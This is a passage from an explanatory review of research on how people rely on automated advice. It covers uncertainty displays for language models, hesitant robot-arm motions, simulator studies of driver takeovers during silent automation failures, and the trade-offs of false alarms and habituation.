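These experiments measure what happens when wrong advice comes with no warning. They don't show whether a visible sign of doubt would have made people more willing to say "I don't know". They also don't show whether the effect is specific to machines, because no group received the same wrong answers from a person.

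### Uncertainty in words and on screen

A language model can express uncertainty in its answer or display it beside the answer. Whether this helps depends on which answers people then reject. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice to use something. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a warning leads a user to reject 20. If the user chooses at random, they reject about four wrong answers and 16 right ones. If the warning helps them choose better, they might reject 15 wrong answers and five right ones. Reliance falls by the same amount in both cases, but only the second is clearly an improvement.

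In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with the model's help. Four of the model's answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, another saw a diagram giving the uncertainty of each step in the argument, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red. A fourth group saw no information about uncertainty. Participants could search the web or follow links to check an answer.

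Highlighting words made participants agree with the model more often. The bar and the diagram didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also made people check other sources less often, perhaps because they felt the checking had already been done. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard for any display to help. The displays may also have been poor indicators of which answers were wrong. They used the model's word probabilities and its own uncertainty ratings. The researchers deliberately didn't select answers for which these measures were accurate, and they balanced the questions for both correctness and level of uncertainty. If high uncertainty was as common on right answers as on wrong ones, participants could not have used it to find the errors.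 The study is therefore better evidence of how people react to such displays than of how much an accurate one could help.

How a model words its uncertainty can affect people's decisions. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", was less effective. *U-Lens* (2026) also cites studies in which uncertainty expressed in words affected both how well people did a task and how much they trusted the model.

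Other additions to an answer have mixed effects. According to research reviewed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, explanations can increase reliance without improving decisions. Access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can increase trust even when the sources barely support the claim. Making people think before they accept advice can reduce overreliance, but it takes extra effort.

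### Robots that pause

Engineers can also build hesitation into a robot's movements. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2017), Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed 40 people a robot arm carrying a cup along the same path at two speeds, with and without a pause. The pause made the robot seem less confident and less competent. Moving faster made it seem more confident, but the pause had a larger effect. Speed had no clear effect on how competent the robot seemed.

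Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, designed a wider range of movements. They showed 55 people four animations of a robot arm approaching an object, and asked which state each one expressed. The hesitant version approached slowly, paused five times and backed away three times:

| Intended state | Viewers who chose it, out of 55 |
|---|---|
| Confident | 47 |
| Curious | 29 |
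| Hesitant | 34 |
| Fearful | 38 |

Viewers could also tell how strongly a robot was hesitating. When they compared two versions of the hesitant movement, 36 thought the one with longer pauses was more hesitant and five chose the one with shorter pauses. When the versions differed in the number of retreats, 54 chose the one with more retreats and one chose the one with fewer. Still, 14 of the 55 viewers mistook the original hesitant movement for fear. Viewers also saw all four animations together and chose from a list that included the four intended states, so they could have matched some by elimination.

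These experiments measured only viewers' impressions, and the viewers had no decision to make. The designers chose when the robot paused, so its pauses did not indicate whether it was likely to fail. To turn such movements into a warning, engineers would have to link them to an accurate estimate of the robot's uncertainty. Bector and colleagues leave that step to future work.

Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) note in *Dance2Hesitate* that people may take a robot's pause as caution in one setting and as a malfunction in another. They may leave the robot alone if they think it is being careful, but step in if they think it has broken down. The team recorded dancers guiding a robot arm towards a tower of wooden blocks with slight, significant or extreme hesitation. The recordings could help engineers design hesitant movements, but the study didn't test how observers would respond.

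The closest evidence of a practical benefit comes from an earlier study by Van den Brule and colleagues, which Bector and colleagues cite. A robot's nonverbal warnings before it performed poorly improved its interaction with people and gave them more realistic expectations of it.

### Displays for silent driving failures

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, measured whether people stepped in. They put 48 experienced drivers in a simulator of a partly automated car, which steers and brakes but relies on the driver to watch the road. Each driver faced six silent failures, in which the car didn't respond properly to a hazard and gave no alert. Three involved a hazard in plain view, such as roadworks ahead, and three involved one that was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car.

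The researchers divided the drivers equally among four versions of the view through the windscreen. One showed boxes around the objects the car had detected, another showed its planned path, a third showed both, and the last added nothing. Half of each group drove by day and half at night. Drivers could see a failure from the displays only by noticing a missing box or a planned path that ran into something.

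Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display, on a questionnaire where scores ranged from 2.3 to 7. Showing the planned path increased trust in the car by 15.5 points, and the combined display increased it by 20.8 points, where trust scores ranged from 0 to 91. Every event was a failure, so the higher trust was not much of a safety benefit.

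Drivers took over in about 85% of the failures the paper counts, and the type of display had no significant effect on this rate. Road conditions mattered much more. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was visible than when it was hidden.

Wang and colleagues still conclude that the displays can help by improving awareness. They estimated this indirect effect by multiplying how much each display raised awareness by how strongly awareness predicted a takeover. For the boxes, the result was statistically significant, at 0.840 × 0.512, or 0.43. But a display's total effect also includes any direct effect that doesn't pass through awareness. For the planned path, the indirect effect was 0.33 and the direct effect was −0.34, so the estimates imply almost no benefit overall, although the direct effect was too uncertain to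 distinguish from zero.

The link between awareness and takeovers could also have another explanation. Drivers filled in the questionnaire after each event, when they already knew whether they had taken over. A driver who had just avoided a collision might report having been more aware, whether or not the display had helped.

The researchers calculated that the study had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, so it can't rule out a real benefit. Their summary lists 218 takeover results, although 48 drivers with six failures each would produce 288. In the discussion, the researchers say that drivers were more aware at night, but their results table shows the opposite. The simulator skipped the rest of an event once a driver had steered or braked far enough, so a "successful" takeover doesn't mean the driver would have avoided the hazard.

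### False alarms and habituation

People may ignore a warning because they have learned that it is usually wrong, or because they have seen it so often that they no longer notice it. The second effect, called habituation, can weaken even an accurate warning. A better detector would reduce false alarms, but someone who has stopped noticing a warning may need to see it less often or in a different form.

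The experiments above provide little direct evidence of either effect, because none of them varied the share of false alarms or followed people through weeks of warnings. A display that works for eight medical questions or six driving failures may not work after a thousand of them.

The best evidence from everyday use concerns the standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that such notices are everywhere on the major platforms, yet users often accept wrong answers without checking. This is consistent with habituation but doesn't prove it. The notice is the same beside right and wrong answers, so even an attentive reader couldn't use it to tell which answers to check.

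People also check automated aids less carefully as they come to trust them, according to a review by Parasuraman and Manzey cited in Marcoccia and colleagues' paper. The paper also cites an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced this overreliance. The drivers in the simulator may have been unusually alert, since they had practised a silent failure beforehand and then faced six more in one drive. A commuter whose car has driven faultlessly for a year would probably be slower to notice a missing box.

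Ignoring an alarm can be the right choice if most alarms are false. Checking is worthwhile when

$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} \times \text{loss avoided by checking} > \text{cost of checking}$$

Suppose it takes one minute to check an alarm, and catching an error saves five. Checking then saves time overall only if more than 20% of alarms are correct. In the earlier example with rare unfamiliar inputs, only 16% of the detector's alarms were correct, so checking them would take more time than it saved. Telling users to check more of them would waste even more time.

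The threshold for responding is much lower when an error could kill someone. If a correct alarm prevents a loss 1,000 times as large as the loss from responding, responding is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 500 is correct. But responding can also be dangerous, as Uber feared when it delayed braking in its test cars, and the loss from responding then includes any crashes it might cause.
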